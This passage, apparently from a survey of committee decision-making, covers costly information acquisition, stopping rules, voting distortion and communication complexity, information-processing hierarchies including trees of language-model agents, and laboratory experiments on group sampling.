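An engineer who gets a call learns that no three colleagues have agreed yet. If everyone reads when called, the manager calls 4.07 engineers on average, so each has an 81% chance of getting a call. Engineers who aren't called could not have changed the result, so the chance that a called engineer's vote matters is 0.346/0.813, or 0.425, and reading is worth $4.25. Everyone who gets a call reads, and the panel reaches 68.3% accuracy, which it could not achieve with a simultaneous vote.

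The manager always needs at least three reports, so the secrecy is essential. An engineer who knew they were among the first three would learn nothing from the call. Reading would again be worth $3.46, and they would toss a coin.

Gershkov and Szentes (2009), in *Optimal voting schemes with costly information acquisition*, proved that a secret sequence of this kind is the best possible procedure for members with identical preferences. Among procedures that always make the best use of the reports, the best one stops once the posterior probability of one answer is high enough. This threshold falls with each report, whereas in Wald's sequential test it stays constant. The manager's rule also has a falling threshold, since it requires a lead of three after three reports, two after four and one after five. When information is cheap enough, though, the organiser can do better by sometimes deciding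 against the evidence, as in the two-juror court.

Falling thresholds also appear when voting itself is a burden. In *An optimal voting procedure when voting is costly*, Bognar, Börgers and Meyer-ter-Vehn (2014) studied voters who know what they want. In a simple version of their model, the best procedure takes votes in sequence, counts abstentions as support for a default option, and stops when one option reaches the required supermajority, which shrinks over time.

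Consulting people in sequence works less well when their initial beliefs differ from those of the person asking. Shen (2025) finds that this difference distorts their incentive to report honestly, partly because they try to guess what the person asking believes.

### Deciding together when to stop learning

Many committees hear their evidence together, so no member can rely on the others to listen. Members may still disagree about when they have heard enough. *Does Majority Rule Produce Hasty Decisions?* (Chan and Suen, 2012) models a committee that watches a single public stream of evidence. At every moment each member votes for one of two options or abstains, and the committee decides once enough members support the same option. The only drawback of waiting for more evidence is the delay, which some members mind more than others.

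When members share control over when to stop gathering evidence, they decide on weaker evidence. In the earlier example with a drifting path, a panel in full control should stop at a posterior of 0.81 for either answer. Now suppose that one engineer controls only the "faulty" verdict, and a colleague will declare the pump sound as soon as the posterior for "sound" reaches 0.60. Waiting is riskier for the engineer, because a short run of misleading evidence could lead the colleague to declare a faulty pump sound. The engineer's best threshold for "faulty" therefore falls to 0.77, or to 0.66 if the colleague will stop at 0.52.

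An overcautious colleague has a similar but weaker effect. If the colleague requires 0.95 before declaring the pump sound, the best threshold for "faulty" falls to 0.79, because waiting for a "sound" verdict takes too long.

One member's impatience can therefore make others hurry. In a committee of three, for example, one member might want to go home and vote for whichever option is slightly ahead, while another leans towards approving a project and the third towards rejecting it. Under majority rule, either of the other two can end the discussion with the impatient member's help, so each may rush to do so before the evidence turns and the other does the same. Chan and Suen showed that a single extremely impatient member can make deliberation collapse almost completely in this way.

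A supermajority rule prevents this when only a few members are impatient. If four of five members must agree, one impatient member cannot end the discussion with a bare majority. One extremely patient member can prolong it forever only if the rule requires unanimity. Supermajority rules tend to make the committee deliberate too long, but in one of the paper's examples, when the evidence is fairly balanced, almost everyone except the impatient members prefers that to a hasty majority decision. If members differ only in their patience, or only in their preferences, most of them prefer majority rule.

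*Deliberating Collective Decisions* (Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues, 2018) combines this work with a related paper and reaches broader conclusions. Committees deliberate longer and decide more accurately when members are more patient, when their preferences are more diverse, or when the rule requires more of them to agree. Under a supermajority rule, diverse preferences have this effect because the vote that completes the majority comes from someone who needed stronger evidence. However, members of balanced committees would all rather let a moderate chair decide when to stop deliberating than require unanimity.

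Disagreement can also encourage members to gather evidence. Zhao (2018), in *Heterogeneity and Unanimity*, found that more polarised committees acquire more information under any given voting rule. The best committee for the designer has one decisive member who leans moderately towards one option. All the others strongly oppose that member and supply the information.

*Collective Sampling* (Zhou, 2023) extended the analysis to almost any rule about who may end the search, including weighted votes and a chair with a veto. Every member pays a running cost until the search ends. If any member can end it alone, the group learns too little. If everyone must agree to stop, the group may learn too much. Conflicting preferences make both problems worse. Letting more combinations of members end the search usually reduces learning.

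Some committees vote separately on whether to end debate. *Deciding When to Decide* (Anesi and Safronov, 2023) showed that the rules for those votes can keep good proposals from reaching a final vote and lead to outcomes worse for everyone. Such rules can still survive, because there may never be enough support on the committee to replace them.

### When learning divides the members

All these stopping models except Zhou's more general one assume that the members would agree if they knew the truth. In *Voting behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Ginzburg (2024) considers members who would disagree if they knew it. For example, a legislature must decide whether to build a railway through regions A and B. Both regions must approve it and share the cost, but only the one that attracts a new factory will benefit. Once the regions know which one that is, the other will block the railway.

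Suppose the benefit is worth 1, each region pays 0.4, and A has a 55% chance of getting the factory. If they approve the railway at once, A gains 0.15 on average and B gains 0.05. News can arrive only if the factory is going to A, so B becomes more hopeful as time passes without news. If there is no penalty for delay, B waits until A's chance has fallen to 40%, the last moment at which A will still agree. There is a 25% chance that news arrives before then and ends the project.

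The wait lowers the railway's total expected value from 0.20 to 0.15. A deadline that forces an immediate vote would restore the total to 0.20 but reduce B's share from 0.15 to 0.05. If the legislature weighs each region by its number of members, a deadline is worthwhile here as long as A has more than 40% of them. Ginzburg finds that minimum waiting periods never help in this model. Deadlines often help, except when the project is costly and the region that receives good news faster has few members.

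In this model, raising each region's payment from 0.4 to 0.45 would increase the chance of approval from 75% to about 82%, even though the railway would be worse for everyone. Approval would become more likely because A would withdraw its support sooner, so B would have to agree sooner.

Deadlines can also help people who want the same thing. *Time to Decide*, by Campbell, Ederer and Spinnewijn, found that uninformed members wait for others to find the answer when the deadline is far away, and that informed members may hide what they know when it is close, so that the others keep searching. A tighter deadline can make the group more accurate, though sometimes the group also takes longer to decide on average.

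### Committees informed by a lobbyist

Members may not need to buy information if someone who wants to persuade them provides it. *Optimally Dictatorial Committees* (Akkar, 2025) adds a lobbyist who wants the committee to approve a policy whether it is good or bad. The lobbyist designs a public test of the policy at no cost and must reveal the result. Members can then pay for private investigations before they vote.

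The best arrangement gives the whole decision to the member who needs the most certainty to approve the policy without further study. Suppose this member needs a probability of 0.8 that the policy is good, and that it is initially equally likely to be good or bad. If the lobbyist left the member less certain, the member might investigate and find a reason to refuse. The lobbyist therefore designs a test that either proves the policy bad or raises the probability that it is good to exactly 0.8. Every good policy passes, and so do a quarter of bad ones. If the decision belonged to someone who needed only 0.6, two thirds of bad policies would pass.

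No other voting rule approves more good policies or fewer bad ones, and the members don't investigate. Akkar showed that more complicated rules don't help, because a posterior that satisfies the most demanding member also gives the others no reason to investigate.

This result depends on the lobbyist being able to run exactly the right test. In a counterexample, the only available tests are a balanced one and one that suits a less demanding member. Under the most demanding member, the lobbyist picks the balanced test, and the committee approves 80% of good policies and blocks 80% of bad ones. Under the less demanding member, it approves every good policy but blocks only a third of bad ones, so neither member is better in every respect. The result also assumes the outcome the lobbyist prefers, in which no member investigates merely because they expect others to.

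### Who pays and who sees the evidence

The models give different answers about whether committees learn too little or too much, largely because their assumptions differ about who pays for the evidence and who sees it.

| Model | Who bears the cost | Who sees the evidence | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persico; Gerardi and Yariv | Each member who buys it | That member | Too few members buy |
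| Martinelli | Each voter, for as much as they choose | That voter | Each voter learns too little |
| Gershkov and Szentes | Each member who gets a call | That member, who then reports it | Members may shirk if they know their position |
| Chan and colleagues | Everyone, through delay | Everyone | Impatient members cut learning short |
| Zhou | Everyone, until the search ends | Everyone | Too little learning if anyone can stop, perhaps too much under unanimity |
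| Ginzburg | Everyone, through delay | Everyone | Learning blocks worthwhile projects |
| Akkar | Nobody for the lobbyist's test, each member for private study | Everyone for the test, one member for private study | The lobbyist reveals only enough to persuade |

If the firm can see who has done the reading, it can pay five engineers $4 each, or $20 in all, for an accuracy of 68.3%. If it can't, it has to rely on bonuses for correct decisions. A lone engineer will read for a bonus of $40, but three need about $84 each and five about $116 each, because each vote is less likely to decide the outcome in a larger group. The expected total payments are about $24 for one engineer, $163 for three and $396 for five. Going from one engineer to three adds about $139 in expected payments, but it raises accuracy by only 4.8 percentage points, which is worth $48 to a firm that values a correct decision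 at $1,000. Such a firm should rely on one engineer.

*Appointed Learning for the Common Good*, by Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Tejada, models a society that can hand a decision to a committee and pay its members. People can buy more accuracy at an increasing cost. In this model too, the committee most likely to be right is small, whether or not its members bear the cost of information themselves.

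## Mathematical models of limited communication and computation

Informed members still have to pass on what they know, and somebody has to combine it. Most elections collect very little of this information. A vote for one of eight candidates carries at most three bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A full ranking of the eight carries about 15 bits. An exact report of how much a voter values each candidate could need infinitely many bits.

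### What ballots leave out

Suppose 100 residents choose one of three sites for a park. Theorists usually assume that each resident's values for the sites add up to 1, so that nobody counts for more than anybody else.

| Residents | Riverside | Hilltop | Station |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 33 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 33 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Total value | 11.56 | 60.39 | 28.05 |

Under plurality voting, each resident names one site and the site with the most votes wins. The riverside wins with 34 votes, against 33 for each of the other two sites. The hilltop is worth 5.2 times as much to the town as the riverside, but the ballots don't show that the riverside's supporters hardly care where the park goes.

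Counting the ballots differently would not solve the problem. The same ballots could also have come from a town where the riverside is the best choice because its supporters care about nothing else and everyone else is almost indifferent. Any counting rule would give the same result in both towns, since it uses only the ballots.

A procedure's distortion is the largest this ratio can be, over all the values that voters might hold. If ties can go to the worst option, plurality voting with m options has a distortion of m²/2 + 1, which is 5.5 for three options and 51 for ten.

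### How many bits a good choice needs

In *Efficient and Thrifty Voting by Any Means Necessary*, Mandal, Procaccia and colleagues (2019) asked how low distortion can go for a given number of bits per voter when the organiser designs both the ballot and the counting rule. If every voter answers the same fixed question and the rule involves no chance, fewer than log₂ m bits per voter, where m is the number of options, give no guarantee on distortion. With fewer possible messages than options, voters who care only about one option must sometimes send the same message as voters who care only about another, so the rule may pick an option that is worthless to everybody.

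With log₂ m bits, the lowest achievable distortion grows with the square of m, and plurality voting achieves this rate. Full rankings take far more bits but improve on it by at most a constant factor. A ranking shows that a voter prefers the riverside to the hilltop, but not by how much.

Asking about strength of feeling is more efficient. In Mandal and colleagues' PrefThreshold procedure, each voter names a few favourite options and chooses a rough value for each from a short list of ranges. The organiser credits each named option with the top of its range, adds up the credits and picks the option with the highest total. In the park example, one extra bit per resident is enough to select the hilltop. If residents name their favourite site and report whether they value it above or below 0.58, the hilltop scores 33 and the other two sites about 20 and 19. In general, the extra bit reduces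 the growth of distortion from m² to m^1.5.

Voters can also rate every option. With 16 options, the procedure could use five ranges with upper limits of 1/256, 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and 1. This ballot takes about 37 bits, compared with 44 for a full ranking and four for a plurality vote. Except in the lowest range, an option's credited value is at most four times its true value. By the argument Mandal and colleagues use, distortion is then at most about 4.3, while under plurality voting it could reach 129.

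To guarantee a distortion of d, PrefThreshold takes about m/d bits per voter, ignoring logarithmic factors, but they could prove only that at least m/d² were necessary. Mandal, Shah and Woodruff (2020), in *Optimal Communication-Distortion Tradeoff in Voting*, proved that any procedure with a fixed question needs about m/d bits. They also showed that about m/d³ bits are necessary and sufficient if the organiser randomly chooses one question to ask every voter. Halving the distortion therefore doubles the length of the message with a fixed question and multiplies it by eight with a random one, although messages are much shorter to begin with when the question is random.

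These limits assume that all voters answer the same question in a predictable way. Mandal and colleagues describe an earlier proposal by Caragiannis and Procaccia in which each voter names one option at random, choosing each option with a probability equal to its value to that voter. In the park example, the expected counts would equal the options' total values of 11.56, 60.39 and 28.05. With many voters, this method nearly eliminates distortion, and each voter sends log₂ m bits. But voters must know their own values precisely and randomise faithfully, which is easier for software than for residents.

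### Worst cases and ordinary cases

All these figures are guarantees for the worst possible set of voters. For a town choosing among ten sites, a lottery with equal chances has a distortion of at most 10, while plurality voting has one of 51, so the lottery is better by this standard. Few people would accept drawing lots instead of holding a plurality vote, because the set of voters that produces a distortion of 51 is very unusual.

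At the other extreme, suppose 1,000 residents have independent random values for three sites, and every way of dividing a resident's total among the sites is equally likely. The best site will be worth about 341 on average and the worst about 326, so even a procedure that always picked the worst site would have a ratio of only about 1.05. Real towns lie between these extremes, because opinions come in blocs and some blocs care more than others. A low distortion bound is most useful as protection where a group with strong preferences could lose to one with weak preferences.

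### Trading rounds for bits

A group can also save bits by asking questions in several rounds, so that later questions depend on earlier answers. The main results on this use a different measure of welfare. Voters and candidates are points in a space, such as a map of political positions, and the loss is the total distance from the voters to the winner. Distortion is the winner's loss divided by the smallest possible loss. No deterministic rule that uses only rankings can guarantee a distortion below 3.

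Plurality Veto is one rule that achieves a distortion of 3. Each candidate starts with one point for every voter who ranks them first. The voters then take turns removing a point from the candidate they like least among those who still have points, and the last candidate with points left wins. Each voter sends only two names, but has to wait for everyone earlier in the queue before sending the second.

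*Tree Plurality Veto* (Chen, Cheng and Wang, 2026) arranges the voters in a tree to shorten the wait. Voters with the same favourite form a group, and a few groups at a time hold a contest among their favourites. The winners go on to contests between larger groups until one candidate remains. Contests at the same level run at the same time, and each voter ranks only the few candidates in their own contest. Each level adds at most 2 to the distortion. The table shows the results of the paper's formulas for 10,000 voters and 1,000 candidates, assuming every candidate is somebody's favourite.

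| Procedure | Rounds | Bits per voter | Distortion at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rankings | 1 | 8,530 | 3 |
| Plurality Veto in sequence | about 10,000 | 20 | 3 |
| Tree with 3 rounds | 3 | 245 | 5 |
| Tree with 4 rounds | 4 | 75 | 7 |
| Tree with 11 rounds | 11 | 20 | 21 |

The extra rounds greatly reduce distortion. *Communication, Distortion, and Randomness in Metric Voting* (2019) proves that if each voter sends b bits in a single round, distortion with m candidates is at least (2m−4)/b − 1. With 1,000 candidates, distortion is therefore at least 98 if each voter sends 20 bits at once, but at most 21 if the same 20 bits are spread over 11 rounds. An assembly in one room can manage 11 rounds more easily than a national electorate.

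### Following a given voting rule with fewer messages

Many groups have already chosen a voting rule and want only to apply it with less effort. Their benchmark is the winner that complete ballots would produce. In *Communication Complexity of Common Voting Rules*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2005) worked out how many bits voters must communicate in the worst case to determine the winner under the most common rules.

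Plurality voting needs about log m bits from each of the n voters, or n log m in all. The Borda count gives a candidate m−1 points for each first place, m−2 for each second place and so on. It needs about nm log m bits, as much as collecting every full ranking. Single transferable vote needs more than plurality but less than Borda. In its single-winner form, also called instant-runoff voting, the candidate with the fewest first places drops out and that candidate's ballots pass to their next choice, and this repeats until someone has a majority.

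Voters name fewer candidates if they are asked for a next choice only when their current choice is eliminated. With 1,000 voters and ten candidates, everyone first names a favourite. The weakest of the ten has at most 100 supporters, who then name another candidate. The weakest of the remaining nine has at most 111, and so on. The count takes at most 2,427 names, compared with 9,000 for complete rankings, and it often ends sooner because a candidate reaches a majority early.

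Conitzer and Sandholm showed that instant-runoff voting with n voters and m candidates needs at most about n(log m)² bits of communication, but they could not rule out a procedure that uses fewer. De Panafieu, Durand and Lang (2026) proved in *The Communication Complexity of Instant-Runoff Voting* that no procedure uses fewer, apart from constant factors. The requirement falls to n log m, the same as for plurality voting, if the candidates can be placed on a line, such as from left to right, and voters always prefer candidates nearer to their own position.

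A group can sometimes save more communication by accepting a nearly winning candidate. Service and Adams (2012), in *Communication Complexity of Approximating Voting Rules*, divide each voter's Borda ranking into equal segments and ask only which segment each candidate belongs to. To guarantee a winner with at least 90% of the top Borda score, their procedure uses 40 segments, or six bits per candidate. With 1,000 candidates, each voter sends 6,000 bits instead of the 8,530 needed for a full ranking. With 100 candidates, the procedure takes 600 bits per voter, more than the 525 needed for a full ranking. For Bucklin voting, which picks the candidate whom a majority places highest, they proved that accepting a result within any fixed factor of the best reduces communication by at most a constant factor.

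### Rules that are hard to compute

De Panafieu and colleagues point out that voters bear the burden of communication, while a machine bears that of computation. For some rules, computation is the larger problem. Kemeny's rule selects the ranking with the fewest disagreements with the voters, counting one disagreement each time a voter puts a pair of options in the opposite order. Ten options have 3.6 million possible rankings, which a computer can check quickly, but twenty have 2.4 × 10¹⁸.

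Some methods avoid checking every ranking, but no known method is fast in all cases. Finding the best ranking is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it could also be used to quickly solve thousands of other problems that seem to have no fast solution. This result, too, concerns the worst case. When most voters broadly agree, the best ranking is often easy to find, and a committee with six options has only 720 rankings to check.

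A simple shortcut is to adopt the voter's ranking that disagrees least with everyone else's. It has at most twice as many disagreements as the Kemeny ranking, which has the fewest possible. The disagreements between two voters can't exceed the first voter's disagreements with the Kemeny ranking plus the second voter's, and averaging over all pairs gives the factor of two.

Such a guarantee limits the number of disagreements but does not determine which option wins. If nine people choose between two options and split five to four, the majority's ranking has four disagreements and the minority's has five. A method that guarantees only to stay within twice the minimum could return either ranking, so a group that needs only a winner may get the option the minority prefers.

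### Hierarchies that save time

People also take time to process information. In *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, Radner (1993) modelled a firm's managers as processors of limited capacity. He judged a hierarchy by how many managers it needs and how long it takes to turn information into a decision. The model suits tasks that managers can divide into parts whose results can be combined in any grouping, such as adding up sales figures or finding the best of many proposals.

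Suppose a manager needs one unit of time to read one report or one colleague's result. A single manager needs 64 units to read 64 reports. If 32 managers read two reports each, they finish in two units. Sixteen of them then each read the result of one of the other sixteen, which takes one more unit. Eight managers combine those results in the same way, then four, then two, then one, which takes four more units. The total delay is 2 + 5 = 7 units. In general, P managers need N/P + log₂ P units for N reports, if the numbers divide evenly.

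| Managers | Delay | Total reading steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 64 |
| 4 | 18 | 67 |
| 8 | 11 | 71 |
| 16 | 8 | 79 |
| 32 | 7 | 95 |
| 64 | 7 | 127 |

The first few managers save a lot of time and add little reading. Doubling their number from 16 to 32 saves one unit of time, and doubling it again saves nothing, because the extra layer of reporting takes as much time as the added managers save. More managers can still be useful when new tasks keep arriving. *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* notes that they can handle a faster flow.

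In Radner's hierarchy, unlike a normal organisation chart, everyone starts by reading raw reports, including the person at the top, and some managers report to a superior several levels above them. In a conventional chart with 31 managers, where each superior has two subordinates and only the lowest 16 managers read raw reports, the same task takes 12 units. The upper levels are idle while the lowest one reads.

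Schulte and Grüner (2003), in *Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I*, modeled managers who make mistakes. The managers look for the best of N proposals by comparing two at a time, and they sometimes discard the better one. If comparisons are right 90% of the time, Radner's hierarchy of 32 managers finds the best of 64 proposals 53% of the time, because the best proposal has to survive six comparisons (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). The conventional chart finds it 52% of the time. A single manager finds it only 14% of the time, because a good proposal read early has to survive dozens of comparisons.

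Radner's hierarchy is therefore both faster and more accurate, and Schulte and Grüner proved that it is always more accurate than the balanced hierarchies they compared it with. The usual trade-off between speed and accuracy is absent partly because the managers in their model make each comparison only once. If the 32 managers decided each comparison by a majority of three independent checks, they would find the best proposal 84% of the time, but they would take longer.

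### Committees, hierarchies and independent approval

Many organisations approve or reject each proposal separately. Sah and Stiglitz (1986) compared two ways of doing this when screeners make mistakes. In a hierarchy, a proposal goes ahead only if every level approves it. In what they called a polyarchy, screeners act independently, so one can approve a proposal that another has rejected. As Schulte and Grüner summarise the result, a hierarchy accepts fewer bad proposals than a polyarchy, but also fewer good ones.

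A majority committee falls between the two. Suppose three screeners make independent errors, and each approves 80% of good proposals and 20% of bad ones.

| Arrangement | Good proposals accepted | Bad proposals accepted | Reviews per good proposal | Reviews per bad proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy (all three must approve) | 51.2% | 0.8% | 2.44 | 1.24 |
| Majority committee | 89.6% | 10.4% | 2.32 | 2.32 |
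| Independent approval (one is enough) | 99.2% | 48.8% | 1.24 | 2.44 |

The review counts assume that screeners look at a proposal one after another and stop once the outcome is certain. When a good proposal gains as much as a bad one loses, the committee does best if half of all proposals are good. If only one in ten is good, the committee loses slightly on average, while the hierarchy makes a profit and needs about 1.4 reviews per proposal, compared with the committee's 2.3. If nine in ten are good, independent approval makes the most profit and needs the fewest reviews.

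A publisher that receives many weak manuscripts therefore has a reason to require several readers to approve each one. But the comparison holds the readers' standards fixed. Readers who know that two more people will check their approvals can be more lenient, which would narrow the differences.

### When reports lose information on the way up

In these hierarchies the managers may make mistakes, but their messages always arrive intact. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) studies trees in which messages lose information and members tend to make the same mistakes. The work was intended for groups of AI agents that are built on language models and have a budget of tokens, the short pieces of text that such models read and write. The mathematics applies to any group with the same structure.

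A coordinator who can read 10,000 tokens has room for only 100 reports of 100 tokens each. A tree of coordinators avoids this limit by having each one read a few reports and pass one answer up. Summarising can only lose information, so a tree would have no advantage if one coordinator could read every agent's full report.

Suppose the agents answer a yes-or-no question and are right slightly more than half the time. Their advantage u is the probability of being right minus the probability of being wrong, so an accuracy of 55% gives an advantage of 0.10. At each level, groups of b agents send their answers to a coordinator, who takes the majority and passes it on. Three things change the advantage on the way:

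- A garbled message reverses the answer with probability e, which multiplies the advantage by γ = 1 − 2e.
- With probability ρ, the whole group gives the same answer and the majority adds nothing.
- Otherwise the answers are independent, and the majority multiplies a small advantage by a factor g, which is 1.5 for groups of three and 1.875 for groups of five.

Together they multiply a small advantage at each level by

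α = γ(ρ + (1−ρ)g).

If α is greater than 1, the signal grows from level to level until it reaches a ceiling. If α is 1 or less, it fades, and a deep enough tree does no better than tossing a coin.

With groups of three, ρ = 0.25, and agents who are right 55% of the time, α is 1.24 if 5% of messages arrive wrong. Five levels, with 243 agents at the bottom, then raise accuracy to 64%, and many more levels would raise it to about 97%. If 15% of messages arrive wrong, α is 0.96, and the answer from the same 243 agents is right only 54% of the time, which is worse than asking one of them. Even with 5% errors, the tree loses much of the agents' information; a single majority vote among 243 independent agents would be right about 94% of the time.

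Even if a tree amplifies the signal, a single agent might make better use of the same tokens by thinking for longer. Liu and colleagues assume that an agent's advantage grows in proportion to x^β, where x is its token budget. A tree's advantage grows roughly in proportion to N^s, where N is the number of agents at the bottom and s = log α / log b. While the advantage is still small, the tree's advantage can grow faster than the single agent's only if s is greater than β.

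In the example with 5% errors, s is 0.19, so doubling the number of agents multiplies the advantage by 1.14. If a single agent's advantage grows with the square root of its budget, doubling that budget multiplies it by 1.41, and the single agent is the better choice. The exponent s cannot exceed one half in trees of this kind, even with perfect messages and independent errors. When the tree is worthwhile, each agent should still have enough tokens for its own work. If β is half of s, for example, each agent should use as many tokens on its own work as the tree uses per agent on messages.

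The model optimistically assumes that shared mistakes are drawn separately in each group, so higher levels can still correct them. But agents built on the same language model may all make the same mistake. If all 243 agents gave the same answer to a quarter of the questions, and were right on 55% of those, adding levels could not raise overall accuracy above 89%. Liu and colleagues tested the boundary at α = 1 only on simulated agents that followed the model's rules, so their results confirm the mathematics but do not show whether the assumptions hold for real agents.

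### Representatives in place of all voters

A large population can save effort by letting a few people vote on everyone's behalf. *A Mathematical Model for Optimal Decisions in a Representative Democracy* (Magdon-Ismail and Xia, 2018) examines how many representatives are best. The best number grows in proportion to the population if extra representatives add nothing to the cost of voting, but only with the logarithm of the population if that cost rises polynomially with the number of representatives.

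The logarithm arises because each added representative removes a roughly constant fraction of the remaining errors. Suppose a correct decision is worth $1 to every resident, a representative costs $1,000, and representatives are independently right 60% of the time. The best number of representatives is then 75 for a population of one million, 167 for ten million and 269 for a hundred million, so each tenfold increase in population raises the best number by only about 100.

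Representatives can also be better judges than the people who choose them. If 81 citizens have probabilities of being right spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.6, perhaps because the question is misleading, a vote of all 81 is right only about 18% of the time. If they form nine groups of nine and each group sends its most competent member, the representatives are right 57% of the time on average, and their majority is right 67% of the time. This depends on the groups' ability to recognise competence. If they picked members at random, the nine representatives would be wrong more often than right.

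### Better-informed members or more members

A committee with a fixed study budget faces the same choice as the designer of a tree, and the exponent β again determines the best option. When each member's advantage is small, a majority vote of n independent members has about √n times the advantage of one member. Splitting the budget equally divides each member's advantage by n^β. The committee therefore gains from having more members if β is below one half and from having fewer if it is above. In Arrhenius and Markström's example, competence rises steadily with study time, so β is 1, which is why the single expert did best.

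When evidence consists of independent readings, the accuracy of a vote can depend on how the readings are divided among the voters. Suppose there are nine readings, each right 60% of the time. One engineer who sees all nine is right 73.3% of the time, and so is a majority vote of nine engineers who see one each. A majority vote of three engineers who see three each is right 71.6% of the time, because a vote doesn't show whether that engineer's readings split three to none or two to one.

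The returns to study often diminish quickly. Suppose a member's accuracy above 50% grows in proportion to study time raised to the power β, where β is one quarter, and one hour of study makes a member right 52% of the time. Nine hours would then make one person right only 53.5% of the time, while a majority vote of nine people who each studied for an hour would be right 54.9% of the time if their errors were independent. Correlated errors would reduce or reverse the group's lead.

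A fixed briefing time for each member also favours smaller groups. If every member needs an hour's briefing before studying, the best plan at this β is for each to study for as long as the briefing took. Eighteen hours would then be enough for a group of nine, which would still be right 54.9% of the time, compared with 54.1% for one member who studied for the 17 hours left after the briefing.

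## Laboratory experiments with human groups

In the laboratory, Reshidi and colleagues observed that three-person groups needing only two votes decided in half the time of groups needing all three, and on weaker evidence than people working alone. The models instead predict that three people who share a goal and watch the same evidence will all want to stop at the same posterior, whether the group needs two votes or three.

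### Three people watching the same evidence

The experiment had 254 participants at a Princeton University laboratory. A computer chose one of two jars at random, and the participants had to guess which one. They watched a dot move along a bar that showed the current probability of each jar, so they didn't have to calculate it themselves. A correct guess paid $2, a wrong one paid nothing, and each minute of watching cost 40 cents. These payments match the earlier example with a drifting path, in which the best stopping threshold is 0.81.

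Some participants worked alone for 30 rounds, while others joined a new random group of three in every round. Under sequential sampling, they could pick a jar at any moment, and group members could see one another's choices. A round ended once two members (under majority rule) or all three (under unanimity) had picked the same jar. Under static sampling, participants chose in advance how long to watch. Majority groups watched for the median of their three chosen times, and unanimity groups watched for the longest. The computer then guessed the more likely jar.

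The static results below come from the working paper, *Individual and Collective Information Acquisition*.

| | Posterior, sequential | Seconds, sequential | Posterior, static | Seconds, static |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.77 | 34 | 0.75 | 42 |
| Majority rule | 0.73 | 23 | 0.74 | 36 |
| Unanimity | 0.82 | 47 | 0.76 | 40 |
| Best rule in theory | 0.81 | 39 | 0.72 | 30 |

Each posterior measures accuracy as the average probability, given the evidence so far, that the more likely jar was the right one. The share of correct guesses would have depended more on luck, because every treatment used the same 15 paths and their mirror images.

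A group can look more careful under unanimity than under majority rule even if none of its members changes their behaviour. People differ in how sure they want to be before deciding, and a unanimous group has to wait for its most demanding member. If three people would stop at posteriors of 0.70, 0.77 and 0.85 on their own, the group will stop at 0.85 under unanimity and at 0.77 under majority rule.

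*Individual and Collective Information Acquisition* compares the real groups with 330,000 simulated ones, each made up of three randomly chosen people who had worked alone. A simulated group decided when its second member had stopped or, under unanimity, when its third had. The simulated unanimity groups closely matched the real ones, so unanimity made groups more accurate simply because they waited for the last person to stop.

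Majority rule did change people's behaviour. Real groups deciding by majority stopped sooner than simulated ones, and on weaker evidence. The second vote, which decided the outcome, came at about the same posterior in the real groups as the first vote did in the simulated groups.

### Why majority groups hurried

One of the two explanations Reshidi and colleagues offer is that people want a say in the decision. Under majority rule, a group can decide before its third member has voted, so anyone who waits for better evidence may miss the chance to take part. Under unanimity, everyone votes before the round ends, so members have no reason to rush.

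The other explanation is that people expect their colleagues to demand less evidence as the round goes on. Waiting is then less attractive because the others may soon end the round on weak evidence, as in Chan and Suen's model of hasty majorities.

The results don't fit a wish to avoid responsibility. Members of unanimity groups voted at about the same posteriors as people working alone, whereas that wish would have made them vote early too, so that somebody else cast the deciding third vote.

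The wish for a say also can't fully explain the shorter times, because members of both kinds of group chose shorter times than people working alone even under static sampling, where every member submits a time and nobody can miss the vote. In unanimity groups, the gap between the shortest and longest choices was typically about 20 seconds, compared with 30 in simulated groups. Members saw one another's choices after each round, and some may have moved towards what they took to be normal.

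### Accepting weaker evidence as time passes

The average posteriors under sequential sampling were fairly close to 0.81, but people didn't apply a constant threshold. For people working alone, a minute's delay increased the chance of stopping as much as a 4.5-percentage-point rise in the posterior did, so someone with a posterior of 0.76 after a minute was about as likely to stop as someone with 0.80 at the start. On one path, several people continued past a posterior of almost 0.80 and then stopped when it was back near 0.50. They would have been about as likely to be right if they had guessed at once, and they would have avoided the cost of waiting.

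Thresholds fell fastest in majority groups. Reshidi, Lizzeri and colleagues (2024) estimate in their *Online Appendix for "Sequential Sampling by Individuals and Groups"* that each five seconds of delay lowered the majority's threshold by almost one percentage point in the second half of a session.

The screen displayed the exact posterior and the rounds had no deadline, so neither uncertainty about the evidence nor an approaching deadline could justify the falling threshold. Practice didn't remove the pattern. People may have reacted to the money they had already spent, although it should not have affected their choice. The working paper gives a reason to doubt this explanation, which is that people also watched for too long under static sampling. But they chose those times before spending anything, so the static results are weak evidence about how people react to past spending.

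People were also more likely to stop just after the posterior had risen quickly. With practice, individuals moved a little closer to the best threshold, averaging 0.78 in the last 15 rounds. Unanimity groups went past it, to 0.84, and took 54 seconds on average.

Under static sampling, individuals chose to watch for 42 seconds on average, 40% longer than the best time of 30 seconds. By the formula from the earlier example, watching that long would lose only about 0.005 of the reward, or one cent. The actual loss was about three times as large, mainly because some people chose times much longer or shorter than the average.

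### Which procedure did best

The table shows the working paper's estimates of each procedure's net value as a share of the $2 reward, adjusted to remove the effect of luck in particular paths.

| | Sequential | Static |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.651 | 0.609 |
| Majority rule | 0.648 | 0.615 |
| Unanimity | 0.660 | 0.614 |
| Best rule in theory | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Every sequential procedure did better than every static one, as Wald's theory predicts. Unanimity did better than the other sequential procedures, but this difference is statistically significant only in this version of the calculation, which assumes that people had constant thresholds.

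The choice between majority rule and unanimity hardly mattered to the participants, because majority groups gave up nine percentage points of accuracy but saved 24 seconds, worth eight percentage points of the reward. The loss of accuracy would matter more to outsiders who are affected by the decision but not by the delay, such as the public in a criminal trial. Static sampling was slightly more accurate than sequential sampling under majority rule (0.74 compared with 0.73), but its posteriors varied much more from round to round, so some groups decided on almost no evidence.

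### Committees that set interest rates

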